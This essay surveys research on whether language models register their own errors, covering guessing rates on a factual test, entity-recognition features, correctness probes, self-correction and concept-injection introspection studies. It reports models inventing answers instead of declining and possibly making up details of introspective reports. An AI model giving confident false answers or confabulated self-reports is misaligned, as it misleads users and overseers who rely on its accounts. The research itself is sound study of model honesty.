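False outputs are easy to count. The firm Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to calculate how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, out of the questions it failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at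 high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. If each of these models failed on 40 questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon about 2.

Gemini 4 Argon's outputs don't show that it has a better internal record of what it knows. A model might guess because none of its states distinguishes known facts from unknown ones, or it might have such a state and guess anyway because its training rewarded answering more than admitting ignorance. A model might also decline whole categories of obscure questions without any sign that it doesn't know the particular fact. The outputs could be identical in all these cases, so the difference must lie inside the models.

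### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for internal states of this kind. It found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether the model recognises a name as one it can recall facts about. Pushing the activations along these directions could make the model decline questions about people whose details it could recall, or invent facts about unknown people when it would otherwise have declined.

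The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before the developers tuned it for conversation, but the directions still affected refusals in the tuned model. This suggests that tuning reused an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted the attention components that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, features associated with being unable to answer are active, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

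This looks like a misrepresentation about the model itself. A state that normally marks an answer as available occurred when none was, so the model invented one. The standard is arguably the model's own too. If tuning preserved the link between this state and answering because it led the model to answer when it could and decline when it couldn't, then on a theory like Shea's, the state's function is to distinguish those cases. But nothing in this mechanism detects the mistake, since the state that should have prevented the invention was itself wrong.

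People make a similar mistake. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite evidence that people's judgements about their own memory can depend on how familiar something feels rather than on access to the memory itself.

### Signals that an answer is wrong

Other studies look for a state that marks a particular answer as wrong. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations at the words containing its answer. The probes could often predict whether the answer was correct. The researchers also had the model answer each question many times and used a probe to select one of the answers. Sometimes this selected a correct answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

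Information about correctness was therefore present in the activations but didn't determine the output. This doesn't show that the network registered an error, because the probe may detect something that usually accompanies mistakes, such as uncertainty between several answers. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of question often failed on others, which suggests there is no single signal for truth. The failures that von Klinski and colleagues found in lie detectors are another reason for caution.

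If a model registers an error, that should change what it does next, so self-correction is a more direct test. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 solve school mathematics problems and then review its own answers, without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two, which means it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

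Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. During training, its accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it began to go back over its earlier steps without having seen examples of this.

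When a model rechecks a step, that doesn't necessarily mean it detected a mistake there. If it rechecks 30 per cent of its correct steps and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, it will fix some errors, but only as a person would by checking every third line of a calculation. If it rechecks 10 per cent of its correct steps and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, something in it must be responding to the errors or to whatever causes them.

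Anqi Zhang and colleagues found a candidate for such a signal in 2025. They trained probes on the activations of reasoning models at each intermediate answer, and the probes predicted with high accuracy whether that answer was right. Stopping the reasoning when the probe gave a high probability that the answer was right shortened the text by 24 per cent without reducing accuracy. So the models were not making full use of the information in their own activations, because they kept checking answers that it indicated were correct.

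### Reporting an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, tests more directly whether a model can register that something is wrong inside it. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text to get a vector for "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that a "thought" might be injected, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

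Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have made up other details of their reports.

The scoring matters because an injected vector can also just make a model more likely to mention the concept. The grading instructions in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, therefore reject answers such as "I detect a" followed by the word, since the model could be claiming to detect the object rather than a thought about it. They also reject answers that deny any injection and then mention the word.

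A model's denial isn't conclusive either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that this had happened. But the researchers translated the activations of its intermediate layers into words and found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

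The document also made the model better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected. The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model was far from perfect, but it was responding to more than a general disturbance.

Singh and colleagues dispute what such results establish. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections too, even after being told to distinguish the two. The group couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used because researchers outside Anthropic can't access their activations.

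They also re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one study, models predicted whether a fact learned in training or a false claim in the prompt would be stronger. For one measure, Llama-3-70B chose the correct label out of three 46 per cent of the time. A simple probe given only the initial vectors for two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time. The labels could thus be predicted from the question without the model's later states.

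Singh and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that models monitor their own states in the strong sense, which requires one state to be about another, separate state. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large could often be right without meeting this requirement.

This objection is serious for claims about introspection but less so for claims about error, because a person who feels that something has gone wrong, without knowing what, has still registered a problem. The more important limitation here is that an injected concept isn't necessarily an error. The injection makes the model's state unusual, but the model hasn't yet got anything wrong.

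Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing for an error. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, as though the model had produced it. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey repeated the experiment but also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model described the word as intentional.

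The text of the conversation was the same both times, so the model must have relied partly on its earlier activations. It treated an output as a mistake when the output didn't fit the state that came before it, much as the brain registers a wrong key press. The standard here is that earlier state rather than an observer's knowledge of the facts, since "bread" is neither true nor false. After the injection, the model accepted a word it had never chosen, so the check can itself be wrong.

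### Which errors current models meet

The guessing rates show that current models produce false outputs. There is also good evidence that some states in language models misrepresent, and the clearest case is the features for familiar names. Researchers can make a model invent an answer or decline to give one by changing these features, and tuning gives a plausible reason to count the invented answer as the model's failure. A critic who thinks tuning only rewards pleasing answers could still reject that reason.

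There is real but narrow evidence that models register their own errors. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned a word that didn't fit its earlier state, and probes on reasoning models can detect which intermediate answers are wrong. These findings come from models that are now well behind the best ones, so they don't settle how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 registers its mistakes. They also don't show that the error signal causes the correction. To test that, researchers could find the state that marks a step as wrong, suppress it, and see whether the model stops going back to that step. They could also activate the same state after a correct step and see whether the model starts looking for a mistake.
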